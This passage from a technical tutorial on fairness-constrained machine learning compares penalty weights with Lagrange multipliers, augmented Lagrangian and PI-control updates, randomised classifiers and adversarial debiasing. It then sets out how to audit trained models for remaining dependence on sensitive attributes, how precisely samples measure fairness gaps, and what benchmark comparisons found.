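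Cotter and colleagues found that additive limits, such as a gap of at most 0.1, tend to work better than multiplicative ones. If a multiplicative limit caps each group's false-positive rate at 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the cap by raising the overall rate.

### A problem that no penalty weight solves

A constraint can also express a problem that a weighted sum cannot solve. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a one-variable example: minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \tau$.

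Since $\cos x$ falls as $x$ rises, the solution is the largest permitted $x$. At $\tau = 0.5$ that is $x = \arcsin 0.5 = 0.524$, where $\cos x = 0.866$. The multiplier follows from setting the slope of the Lagrangian to zero:

$$-\sin x + \lambda \cos x = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{0.5}{0.866} = 0.577$$

The penalised version minimises $\cos x + \beta \sin x$. This curve bends downwards over the whole interval, so its lowest point is always at an end, where the value is either 1 (at $x = 0$) or $\beta$ (at $x = \pi/2$). A weight below 1 therefore gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit, while a weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which satisfies it with far more slack than necessary. Using the correct multiplier, $\beta = 0.577$, as a fixed weight does not help, because the constrained solution $x = 0.524$ is then the highest point on the curve.

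A fixed weight can still work if the penalty applies only to the excess over the limit. Minimising $\cos x + 10 \max(0, \sin x - 0.5)^2$ gives $\sin x = 0.531$, slightly above the limit of 0.5, and the excess shrinks as the weight grows. Ramirez and colleagues criticise adding the constrained quantity itself to the loss, but they exempt classical penalty methods like this one.

### How much the classification test shows

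Ramirez and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half in each class, and required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for class 0. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and as learning rates for the multiplier.

None of the 20 penalty weights brought the average to 70%. The 14 smallest left it between 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or higher. The Lagrange multiplier brought the average to 70% with 15 of the 20 learning rates. The other five, one of which was zero, were too low. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the penalty weight that came closest to 70%.

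The test shows that the multiplier's learning rate is easier to choose than a penalty weight. It does not rule out a weight that works, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find one. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the neighbouring grid values 1 and 2.15. A fixed weight of 1.83 would probably have given much the same model.

The constraint also applied to probabilities, not decisions. The constrained model misclassified 15.75% of the points, so it assigned at most 65.75% of them to class 0. If 70% of the decisions had to be class 0, the model would fail that requirement despite meeting its constraint in training.

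Searching for a penalty weight takes time. In another test, where a network had to switch off at least half of its weights, a bisection search took seven training runs to get within one percentage point of the limit. Training with a multiplier increased the time per run by 5% in the classification test and by 2% in this one.

Ramirez and colleagues list several points in favour of penalties. Penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no meaningful threshold. They fit standard training code, and moderate tuning is often good enough. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the remedies add more settings. A limit that holds on the training data may also fail on new data, though the same is true of a penalty. *Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) studied pruning, which shrinks a network by removing weights, and limited how far any group's accuracy loss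 could exceed that of the whole population. The method reliably met the limits in training, but neither it nor the alternatives tested removed the disparities on unseen data.

Their strongest argument for constraints is that they improve accountability, because raising a stated tolerance is a visible change that someone can contest, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning.

### A quadratic adversary is a damped multiplier

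The two approaches are closer than this debate suggests. Let $c(\theta)$ be the vector of signed group gaps, and give an adversary one weight per gap with the objective

$$w \cdot c - \frac{\|w\|^2}{4\beta}$$

This is the earlier method of writing a squared gap as a maximum. The best weights are $w = 2\beta c$, and the maximum is $2\beta\|c\|^2 - \beta\|c\|^2 = \beta\|c\|^2$.

A predictor that minimises $L + \beta\|c\|^2$ is therefore playing against this adversary. The Lagrangian for the constraint $c = 0$ is $L + \lambda \cdot c$, which is the same objective without the quadratic term. The difference shows up in the ascent steps:

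$$w \leftarrow \left(1 - \frac{\eta}{2\beta}\right) w + \eta\, c \qquad\qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\, c$$

The multiplier accumulates the gap from every step. The adversary does the same, but its total also shrinks by a fraction $\eta/(2\beta)$ at each step, which is 2% when $\beta = 2.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

A penalty leaves some dependence because the adversary's weight, with its 2% loss, can hold steady only if a remaining gap keeps replenishing it. In the running example, the weight must be 0.5 to balance the reduction in accuracy, and $w = 2\beta c$ then requires a gap of 0.1. A multiplier has no such loss, so it can stay at 0.5 with no gap. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary's behavior approaches that of a multiplier.

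The entries of the matrix $W$ used to compute ERMI are also damped Lagrange multipliers. Once the program subtracts the values that $W$ takes under independence, each entry multiplies one cell's departure from independence.

### Why multipliers overshoot

Without the projection, $\lambda$ equals its starting value plus $\eta_\lambda$ times the sum of all violations so far. It therefore peaks just as the gap falls to $\tau$ and, like the cycling adversary described earlier, can push the gap below $\tau$. The multiplier decreases only while the gap is below $\tau$.

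Whether the swings die out depends on the predictor, because the multiplier has no damping of its own. With one parameter and small steps, what matters is the curvature of the Lagrangian in $\theta$ at the solution. Positive curvature shrinks the swings, zero curvature gives the endless circling of the earlier $\theta\phi$ example, and negative curvature makes the swings grow. In the cosine problem the curvature is

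$$-(\cos x + \lambda \sin x) = -(0.866 + 0.289) = -1.155$$

so plain dual ascent cannot settle at the solution. Ramirez and colleagues report that it oscillated or stopped at an end of the interval, depending on $\tau$. Plain ascent worked in their classification test, where the cross-entropy loss supplies curvature.

### Adding damping without losing the limit

The quadratic adversary is stable but leaves a gap, and the multiplier removes the gap but may oscillate. The augmented Lagrangian, which dates from 1969, uses both. For an equality constraint with violation $v(\theta)$, it is

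$$L(\theta) + \lambda v(\theta) + \frac{\omega}{2} v(\theta)^2$$

As derived above, the last term is the contribution of a quadratic adversary with $\beta = \omega/2$. It is zero when the constraint holds, so it does not change the solution.

In the cosine problem, the squared term adds $\omega \cos^2 x = 0.75\,\omega$ to the curvature at the solution. The total curvature is positive once $\omega$ exceeds 1.54, so the solution becomes a local minimum. Once $\omega$ exceeds 4.62, the solution is the lowest point on the interval.

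Proportional–integral (PI) control reaches the same end by changing the multiplier's update. Engineers use PI controllers to hold a temperature or a speed at a set value. The controller responds to the sum of past errors and also to the current error. For a multiplier, the rule is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta_\lambda v_t + \omega\,(v_t - v_{t-1})\big)$$

While the violation shrinks, the last term is negative and slows the rise of $\lambda$, which reduces the overshoot. Optimisation researchers call this update dual optimistic ascent. With $\omega = 12$, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the solution of the cosine problem at every tolerance they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

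Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that the two remedies are the same for equality constraints. The main idea is short. The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian is

$$\nabla L + (\lambda + \omega v)\,\nabla v$$

so the predictor's step uses the accumulated violations in $\lambda$ plus $\omega$ times the current one, which is exactly what a PI controller computes. With matching starting values, the two methods train the predictor through an identical sequence of parameters, even with an optimiser such as Adam.

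For inequality constraints, the sequences differ, but the methods can settle at the same points. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien showed that, under standard regularity conditions, every strict local solution of the constrained problem is one of these points if $\omega$ is large enough and the learning rates are small enough. This guarantee applies only to training that starts near a solution.

A very large $\omega$ makes the objective much steeper in some directions than in others, so the predictor must be trained with smaller steps. A sensible schedule from the augmented Lagrangian literature starts with a moderate $\omega$ and raises it when the constraint violation stops shrinking.

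The equivalence assumes one predictor step per multiplier update. If the program takes several, then from the second step onwards it is minimising the ordinary Lagrangian with a frozen multiplier, and in the cosine problem it would drift towards an end of the interval. In that case the developer should add the squared term explicitly. For an inequality constraint, the extra terms are

$$\frac{1}{2\omega}\Big( \max(0, \lambda + \omega v)^2 - \lambda^2 \Big)$$

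They have no gradient once the slack exceeds $\lambda/\omega$, so they do not push the predictor further below the limit.

### Duality gaps and randomised classifiers

Suppose a developer can deploy only one of two models from the running example. The perfect classifier has no errors and a gap of 0.2, and the adjusted classifier has a 10% error rate and no gap. With a tolerance of 0.1, only the adjusted classifier is acceptable, so the lowest achievable error rate is 10%.

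Under the Lagrangian, the perfect classifier scores $0.1\lambda$ and the adjusted one scores $0.1 - 0.1\lambda$. The perfect classifier has the lower, better score when $\lambda < 0.5$, and the adjusted one does when $\lambda > 0.5$. The lower of the two scores peaks at 0.05, when $\lambda = 0.5$. The difference between the true optimum, 0.10, and this dual value, 0.05, is the duality gap. Convex problems have no such gap under mild conditions, but training a neural network is not a convex problem.

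The duality gap prevents training from converging. Dual ascent raises $\lambda$ when the current model is the perfect classifier and lowers it when the current model is the adjusted one, so training keeps alternating between the two. The final model is whichever one was current when training stopped.

Picking one of the two alternating classifiers at random for each applicant gives an average error of 5% and an average gap of 0.1. This mixture meets the limit and attains the dual value exactly. Several guarantees for constrained fair classification hold only for such mixtures.

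The best-known formulation comes from Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. They express independence by limiting how far each group's selection rate may rise above or fall below the overall rate. For separation, they apply the same limits within each outcome class. These limits are linear in the rates, and the rates of a mixture of classifiers are averages of its members' rates, so the problem becomes linear once mixtures are allowed.

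Each round has two steps:

1. The program sets the multipliers. Each one grows exponentially with its constraint's accumulated violation, and a constant $B$ caps their total.
2. An ordinary learning algorithm trains a classifier on reweighted data. With two equal groups and a multiplier $\lambda$ on group 0's excess selections, accepting someone from group 0 costs $\lambda$ more, and accepting someone from group 1 costs $\lambda$ less.

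The output is a uniform mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. Agarwal and colleagues proved that its error is close to that of the best mixture that meets the limits, and that it violates the limits only slightly. For independence with two groups, $B = 10$ and an optimisation accuracy of 0.05, their guarantee requires about a million training runs in the worst case and still permits violations of 0.11 on the training data. The program checks its progress each round, so it can stop much earlier. The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm finds the best classifier every time, which no one can guarantee for a neural network.

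Cotter and colleagues reduced the size of the mixture. After training, their method evaluates each saved model's error and constraint violations, then solves a linear program for the best mixing probabilities. With $m$ constraints, the mixture needs at most $m + 1$ models. The example has one constraint and needs two models.

A mixture can give two identical applicants different decisions. Its guarantee also holds only on average, and here half of the decisions come from a classifier with twice the permitted gap. To get a single model instead, Agarwal and colleagues try a grid of multiplier values and keep the best classifier. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for independence and two for separation. With four groups, it has three and six, which they consider too computationally demanding.

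The augmented Lagrangian is another way to avoid mixtures. *AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) proved that the augmented Lagrangian has no duality gap under fairly mild conditions, even for nonconvex models. If the multipliers converge to their optimal values, the last model is close to optimal without averaging. But the theorem requires the algorithm to get closer to the global minimum over $\theta$ at each step, which is as hard to guarantee for a neural network as Agarwal and colleagues' assumption.

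Closing the gap also does not make the single model as accurate as the mixture. In the two-classifier example, the augmented dual value rises from 0.05 to 0.10, which is the error of the adjusted classifier. The mixture's average error is still 0.05.

Boero and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS by limiting how much predictions could change with a person's recorded gender or race. The multipliers moved more smoothly, and the share of decisions that changed when only the recorded gender changed fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. This is weak evidence about independence, since a model that never receives gender as an input would score 0% even if its predictions depended on gender through other features.

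### Limits on decisions, which have no gradient

A selection rate counts thresholded decisions, so it has no useful gradient. The usual substitute is the average score, so the model in the classification test could satisfy its constraint and still make too few class-0 decisions.

Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the predictor needs the gradient. The multiplier's update needs just the value of the violation. Their method therefore gives the two players different versions of the constraint:

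- The predictor descends $L(\theta) + \lambda\,\tilde{v}(\theta)$, where $\tilde{v}$ is a smooth stand-in for the violation, such as one that replaces each decision with a sigmoid.
- The multiplier rises or falls with the true violation $v(\theta)$, measured on decisions.

If the average score meets the limit but the decisions do not, $\lambda$ keeps rising until the decisions meet it too. The theory requires $\tilde{v} \ge v$, and the guarantee is again for a mixture of models. The mixture nearly satisfies the true limits, but its accuracy is guaranteed only relative to models that satisfy the stricter stand-in limits. The min–max convergence theorems do not apply here because the players have different objectives.

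Yaghini and colleagues keep a shared objective and use a softmax whose sharpness the developer can adjust. As the softmax gets sharper, the soft rate approaches the true rate, but the gradient vanishes except in cases near the decision boundary.

The small-batch bias of a squared gap, described earlier, also distorts the multiplier updates. If a perfectly fair classifier accepts half of each group, the squared gap in a batch with 16 people from each group averages 0.031. With a tolerance of 0.01, $\lambda$ will keep rising on average indefinitely.

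The signed gap does not have this bias, because chance differences in opposite directions cancel. The developer can impose the limits $g \le \tau$ and $-g \le \tau$ with one multiplier each. The estimates are still noisy. Hashemizadeh and colleagues reduced the noise with replay buffers, which reuse measurements from recent batches. They imposed only upper limits on each group's excess accuracy loss, because with limits on both sides the permitted region was small compared with the noise.

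### An adversary and a multiplier in one loop

With a few discrete groups, the program can calculate the gaps directly, and the multipliers are the only adversary it needs. A continuous attribute, or a score that could depend on the attribute in complicated ways, may require a trained adversary to measure the dependence. Training then has three players:

```
start with λ = 0 and an adversary fitted to the pretrained predictor

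for t = 1, ..., T:
    repeat K times:                          # adversary: fastest
        draw a batch, θ frozen
        φ ← φ + η_φ ∇_φ D(θ, φ)
    draw a fresh batch, φ and λ frozen       # predictor
    θ ← θ − η_θ ∇_θ [ L(θ) + λ D(θ, φ) ]
    every M rounds:                          # multiplier: slowest
        d ← D(θ, φ) on a large held-out batch
        λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ (d − τ))
```

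Because the multiplier depends on the adversary's measurement, an under-trained adversary makes the model appear to satisfy the constraint too early, and $\lambda$ falls when it should rise.

In the running example, an adversary whose weights are at 30% of their best values measures only 51% of the true dependence. If it always lags by that much and the tolerance is 0.01, the multiplier settles when the true dependence is 0.0196. The gap is then 0.14 instead of 0.1, even though the constraint appears to hold exactly in the log. A lagging adversary also weakens the gradient under a fixed penalty, but $\beta$ keeps the value the developer chose.

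If the lag varies, training can cycle slowly. As $\lambda$ falls, the predictor depends more on the attribute, the adversary eventually detects this, and $\lambda$ rises again. Updating $\lambda$ rarely, and only after extra adversary steps, reduces this risk. An overfitted adversary instead drives $\lambda$ too high, which pushes the model towards constant predictions. The program above therefore measures the violation on held-out data, which the developer can't reuse for the final check.

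Giuliani and Lombardi trained their models in a loop of this kind. To limit the lag of the two-network adversary, they carried its parameters over from one predictor step to the next and trained it for another 50 epochs each time, instead of 1,000 from scratch. Their objective was slightly different from the Lagrangian:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \max(0,\; D(\theta) - \tau)$$

The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is now never negative, so gradient ascent can raise $\lambda$ but never lower it. Instead, the penalty becomes zero when the measured dependence is below the tolerance. An under-trained adversary then removes the penalty, and every noisy batch above the tolerance raises $\lambda$ permanently. On one census dataset with a tolerance of 0.4, the average dependence on the training data ended at 0.35 or 0.36 with all three measures tested, so the models reduced dependence more than the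 limit required. A multiplier that can only rise could explain this.

An adaptive weight does not guarantee compliance either. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, used the same kind of penalty with a measure of how well a chosen function of the sensitive attribute predicts the output. When they trained a neural network to predict income with age as the sensitive attribute, the penalty reduced the measure from 4.09 to about 0.9, still more than four times the limit of 0.20.

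### Choosing a method

Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements that are not negotiable and penalties for preferences. This is a good rule when the program can measure the violation reliably. If a regulator or a company policy limits the gap in selection rates between a few groups, the developer should constrain the signed gaps, update the multipliers with the true decision rates, and train the predictor on smooth approximations of those rates. Plain dual ascent is worth trying first, and PI control is the next step if the gap oscillates.

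The rule is less convincing when only a neural adversary can measure the dependence. It is then safer to start with a fixed penalty weight, which a bad measurement cannot lower. The developer can replace the weight with a multiplier once the adversary keeps up with the predictor and gives similar measurements on held-out data. For a continuous attribute, the polynomial version of maximal correlation avoids most of this difficulty because the program can solve for it again at each step.

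Sometimes the developer has no limit in mind and wants to show decision-makers how much predictive performance is lost at each level of fairness. A sweep over $\beta$ is simple, but it can jump from one end of the trade-off to the other, as in the cosine problem. A sweep over $\tau$ can also reach the points in between and lets the developer space them evenly, though each point still takes a full training run.

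A randomised mixture makes sense only if the organisation is willing to tell a rejected applicant that they might have been accepted under another random draw. Most organisations will want a single model, and they should measure its fairness gap directly, because the mixture's guarantee does not apply to its individual models.

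## Checking the trained model for remaining dependence

The dependence reported in a training log is measured by a single adversary, trained while the predictor was still changing. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how reliable this measurement is. They trained a network to turn tweets into representations that predict sentiment, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the same representations. After 50 epochs the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, as if the attribute had been removed, since the groups were equal in size and guessing would give 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new adversary with the same architecture on the same tweets, and its accuracy reached 56.0%.

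They found the same pattern when the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user:

| Task | Attribute | New adversary, ordinary training | New adversary, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training adversary's accuracy ended within four percentage points of 50% in every row. With groups of equal size, an accuracy of 56.0% means that someone could use the representation to make decisions with a selection-rate gap of 0.12, and 63.1% means a gap of 0.26.

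Strengthening the adversary during training helped only a little. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the main task. Restarting the adversary from new weights every few epochs did not help.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, narrowed the finding in a 2019 reply, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They repeated the age and gender experiments and tested the new adversaries on other people's writing. On new authors from the same collection, accuracy was still 53.5% for age and 53.7% for gender. In six of eight tests on other collections, it was within two points of 50%. The exceptions were age on blogs (55.1%) and gender on a new set of Twitter authors (52.6%). They concluded that the adversaries had mostly learned patterns peculiar to one sample. They did not retest race,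 for which Elazar and Goldberg had found 59.7% on unseen tweets. An audit should therefore use data from new people, drawn from the population that the model will serve.

### Later tests with stronger adversaries

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, attacked three adversarially trained representations of census data. Against the method of Madras and colleagues, an adversary with eight hidden units, like the one used in training, reached 72.1% accuracy, and one with three layers of 200 units reached 84.6%. For another method, a simple preprocessing step raised the adversary's accuracy from 50.0% to 85.2%.

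In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on six datasets, using software that automatically searches for the best attacking model. A gradient-reversal method made fair decisions on COMPAS, but its representation still revealed the attribute. When methods added randomness or rounded the representation coarsely, the attacks came close to chance at high penalty weights. Cerrato and colleagues explain these results with a theorem that a deterministic network with one-to-one activation functions cannot remove any information. The theorem is too strong as stated, because the weights can merge different inputs. A layer of zero weights, for example, erases everything. But a network that only moves the groups closer together still leaves differences that a sensitive adversary can find.

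Recent results are mixed. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a newly trained logistic regression could still recover much of the information about the attributes after adversarial training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports more success, with adversarial training lowering the AUROC for predicting the attribute from 0.746 to 0.542, where 0.5 is chance. But its adversaries were linear, so the result is little evidence that nonlinear dependence was removed. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which tests whether language-model representations of medical records reveal race, uses a two-layer network as well as logistic regression to detect nonlinear dependence.

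All these tests attack internal representations. An audit should attack the representation if the organisation shares it with others, but the score if that is all anyone uses.

### The audit in order

1. Freeze the predictor and its decision threshold. Set aside people who played no part in training, tuning or multiplier updates, and divide them into three parts, keeping all records of one person together.
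2. On the first part, train several fresh adversaries from new random weights. They should include a logistic regression, boosted trees, and networks both smaller and larger than the training adversary.
3. Pick the strongest adversary on the second part and evaluate it once on the third. A flexible adversary can fit any finite sample, as Giuliani and Lombardi warn, so its result on its own training data is worthless.
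4. Compare the result with the no-information baseline. For independence this is a log loss of $H(A)$, a balanced accuracy of 50% or an AUROC of 0.5.
5. Attack a model trained without the fairness penalty in the same way. If the adversaries find nothing there either, although the groups' decisions clearly differ, the audit is too weak.
6. Compute the signed group gaps in actual decisions, with confidence intervals, and repeat the audit for models trained with other random seeds.

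### Bounds that hold for every adversary

Apart from sampling error, a newly trained adversary gives only a lower bound on the remaining dependence. Some methods restrict the model so that they can also compute an upper bound.

Balunović and colleagues use normalizing flows, which are invertible networks, to calculate exactly how likely each representation is in each group. No adversary can then have a balanced accuracy above $(1+\Delta)/2$, where $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of representations. On the census data this bound was 61.1%, and the strongest adversary they tried reached 59.6%. Task accuracy was 84.4%, compared with about 86% for the adversarial methods. Even with a bound of 61.1%, the groups' selection rates can differ by 0.22. The guarantee also holds only for the estimated distribution of the original data, and the method needs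 each person's group to encode their record.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid estimating that distribution. A decision tree sorts people into $k$ cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same representation. The best any adversary can do is to guess, in each cell, the group that is more likely to land there. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\big(P(\text{cell } i \mid A=0),\; P(\text{cell } i \mid A=1)\big)$$

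The procedure puts exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals around the group shares in each cell and combines them into a bound that holds with 95% confidence. In one example on health data, a classifier had a measured gap of 0.262 and the bound was 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the bound. The bound can be loose, though. In one transfer task, it was 0.73 for a classifier whose measured gap was at most 0.20.

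An auditor doesn't need an adversary to check a yes/no decision. Because the decision has only two possible values, a confidence interval for the gap in decision rates between groups already limits how well any adversary could predict the group from the decision. Rounding a score to, say, ten values before anyone uses it allows a similar guarantee.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, train a separate adversary and compute a confidence interval for the gap it achieves on held-out data. If the upper limit exceeds the tolerance, the program returns no model. The guarantee accounts for sampling error but assumes that the adversary is optimal, so it may not hold if the adversary is weak.

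### Equal average scores, unequal decisions

The uncorrelated score described earlier had equal group averages but unequal decisions. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the gap between the groups' selection rates changes direction with the threshold. Group 0 has five people with scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and group 1 has six people with scores of 0.5. Both averages are 0.5. A threshold of 0.45 selects a fifth of group 0 and all of group 1, a gap of 0.8. A threshold of 0.6 selects a fifth of group 0 and nobody from group 1, a gap of 0.2 in the opposite direction.

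The difference in average scores equals the signed difference in selection rates, integrated over all thresholds. Here group 0's selection rate is 0.8 lower over a range of thresholds 0.1 wide and 0.2 higher over a range 0.4 wide, so the differences cancel and the averages agree. Han and colleagues propose integrating the absolute difference instead, which gives 0.16.

Equal selection rates at one threshold are not enough either. If group 0 has scores of 0.35 and 0.55 and group 1 has scores of 0.45 and 0.65, a threshold of 0.5 selects half of each group, but a threshold of 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.5. (Han and colleagues print 0.67, which is a slip.)

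Independence of the full score rules out all such cases, because it equalises selection rates at every threshold. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the converse also holds, so equal selection rates at every threshold guarantee that the score is independent of the group. When a score can take infinitely many values, equal rates at a finite set of thresholds do not guarantee independence. The same relationships hold between error rates and separation.

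An auditor should plot both groups' selection rates against the threshold, especially if the threshold may change later. The largest gap on the plot must be bigger than a gap at one fixed threshold to count as evidence of dependence. With 200 people per group, the largest gap exceeds about 0.136 in 5% of audits even when the score has the same distribution in both groups.

### How precisely a sample measures a gap

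If $n_0$ and $n_1$ people have selection rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}}$$

With 200 people per group and rates near 0.5, the standard error of the gap between two groups' rates is $\sqrt{0.00125 + 0.00125} = 0.05$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a measured gap of 0.02 has an interval from −0.08 to 0.12. This interval includes zero, but it also extends beyond 0.1, so the test does not establish that there is a gap or that the model meets a tolerance of 0.1. A measured gap of 0.02 would differ significantly from zero only with about 5,000 people per group.

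Sampling noise produces an absolute gap between groups even when the model is perfectly fair. With two groups of 200 people, the gap averages 0.04. With five groups of 200, the difference between the highest and lowest rates averages 0.08.

The smallest group limits the precision. If one group has 200 people and the other has 10,000, the standard error is still 0.036. The sample sizes in the formula are also numbers of people, not records. Elazar and Goldberg's age and gender data contain up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users, and 1,000 tweets from one user provide much less information than 1,000 independent cases.

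Varying the random seed shows how much the result depends on the training run, which is a separate uncertainty from sampling error. Averaging over ten seeds removes little of the sampling error if all ten models are tested on the same 400 people. Luo and colleagues trained each method 20 times on different random training sets and counted how often the gap exceeded the limit. That count is useful, but 20 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 14%. Bringing that upper bound below 10% takes 29 runs without a violation.

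Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap also tends to understate that model's true gap. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 0.1, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.05. The smallest absolute gap among the 20 measurements averages about 0.02. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, four earlier methods, including that of Madras and colleagues, stayed within the limit on the validation data used to tune them but often exceeded it on test data. The final gaps must be measured on people whose data were not used to choose the model, and a developer whose model fails the final test needs new data before testing another.

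### What changes for separation

The fresh adversary now also receives the true outcome, and the baseline is the accuracy of an adversary that receives only the outcome. Another option is to balance the groups within each outcome class, which brings the baseline back to 50%. Elazar and Goldberg did this for a model trained on data in which sentiment and race were correlated. The fresh adversary was 73.5% accurate after ordinary training and 60.6% after adversarial training, both above the 50% achievable from sentiment alone.

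Separation gaps are estimated from fewer people because they compare only people with the same true label. If 20% of each group of 200 is truly positive, only 40 people per group determine the true-positive rate. With rates near 0.5, the standard error of the gap in true-positive rates is 0.11, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 1,000 people per group. The usual standard-error formula is unreliable when an observed rate is 0 or 1. If a classifier accepts all ten truly positive members of a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate is 69% to 100%.

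Separation also involves two gaps. If each gets a 97.5% interval, both intervals will contain the true gaps at least 95% of the time. Jovanović and colleagues extend their certificate to separation by applying it within each outcome class.

### What to report

The table shows the information another person needs to judge a model, with entries for an imaginary classifier.

| Item | Example entry |
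|---|---|
| Criterion | Separation, two groups |
| Dependence measure | ERMI within each outcome class, on predicted probabilities |
| Penalty weight or tolerance | $\beta = 2.5$, fixed after ten epochs of gradual increase |
| Training adversary | One matrix $W$ per outcome class, five steps per predictor step |
| Fresh adversaries | Logistic regression, boosted trees, two networks; best held-out log loss 0.692, outcome-only baseline 0.693 |
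| Seeds | Ten, none discarded; standard deviation of the true-positive gap 0.02 |
| Model-selection rule | Most accurate of 60 saved models with both validation gaps below 0.05 |
| True-positive gap, held out | 0.80 − 0.77 = 0.03, interval −0.035 to 0.095, 400 people per group |
| False-positive gap, held out | 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, interval −0.013 to 0.033, 1,600 people per group |

These figures support the claim that both gaps are below 0.1, but not that both are below 0.05, even though both measured gaps are smaller than 0.05.

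## What comparative experiments have found

Developers have to choose a training method before they have a model to audit, so their main guide is experiments that run several methods on the same data.

### Adversarial penalties against direct ones

The broadest of these comparisons is the Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*), for which Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, all with yes/no outcomes and two groups. They prepared every dataset in the same way and compared five methods for independence. Two of the methods use an adversary, which reads the prediction in one and an internal representation in the other (Madras and colleagues' method). Each of the other three penalises a quantity that can be computed without an adversary: the difference between the groups' average scores (a gap penalty), an estimate of mutual information, or HSIC.

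HSIC, which had not been a popular baseline, gave the best overall trade-off between fairness and predictive performance. The adversarial methods were unstable, and changing the penalty weight did not move the model along the trade-off in a controllable way, as it generally did with the direct penalties.

It is less clear how far this counts against adversarial training in general. Han and colleagues used gradient reversal for both adversarial methods, and chose it for stability. But gradient reversal normally updates the predictor and adversary simultaneously, with one adversary step per predictor step, which is the less stable scheme described earlier. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against that implementation, but little evidence about an adversary that starts well fitted and takes five steps for each of the predictor's. Han and colleagues also found that fairness curves were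 generally unstable during training, while accuracy curves were stable, so non-adversarial methods need monitoring too.

The pooled results also include a dataset where ordinary training produced a very small gap. Before comparing methods, Han and colleagues trained ordinary models ten times on each of 27 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, and marked seven combinations as having too little bias for fairness tests. In one of these, which predicts whether people have moved house, the independence gap between men and women was 0.18 ± 0.17 percentage points. The pooled plot for tabular data divides each method's gap by the gap from ordinary training, and dividing by 0.18 mostly amplifies noise. There is no equivalent plot for adversarial methods on images, or for adversarial methods that target separation.

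Liu and colleagues, who proposed the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, give more detailed figures comparing it with the others below on one dataset, Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether income exceeds $50,000, and gender is the sensitive attribute. Entries are percentages or percentage points, with standard deviations.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Independence gap | Gap in true-positive rates |
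|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Adversary | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Maximal correlation, estimated by networks | 80.1 ± 1.4 | 3.8 ± 0.8 | 6.8 ± 3.8 |
| Mutual information, no adversary | 81.8 ± 0.5 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 12.5 ± 2.4 |
| Distance covariance | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 4.8 ± 1.7 | 12.4 ± 1.4 |
| Gap in average scores | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
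| HSIC | 82.9 ± 0.2 | 2.7 ± 0.5 | 18.5 ± 1.2 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 ± 0.5 | 2.4 ± 0.9 | 2.3 ± 1.0 |

The adversary lowered accuracy by four points without changing the average independence gap. If this result comes from ten runs, as the main results do, the 95% interval for the mean gap is about 11 to 22 points. A working fairness penalty should improve fairness at least somewhat when it lowers accuracy, so the training probably failed rather than reaching a poor trade-off.

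The maximal-correlation penalty in the third row also requires an inner maximisation, because it estimates the correlation with neural networks. It still reduced the independence gap to 3.8 points, with as little spread between runs as the gap penalty, but had the lowest accuracy in the table. Training networks against the predictor therefore does not by itself explain the problems with the log-loss style of adversary.

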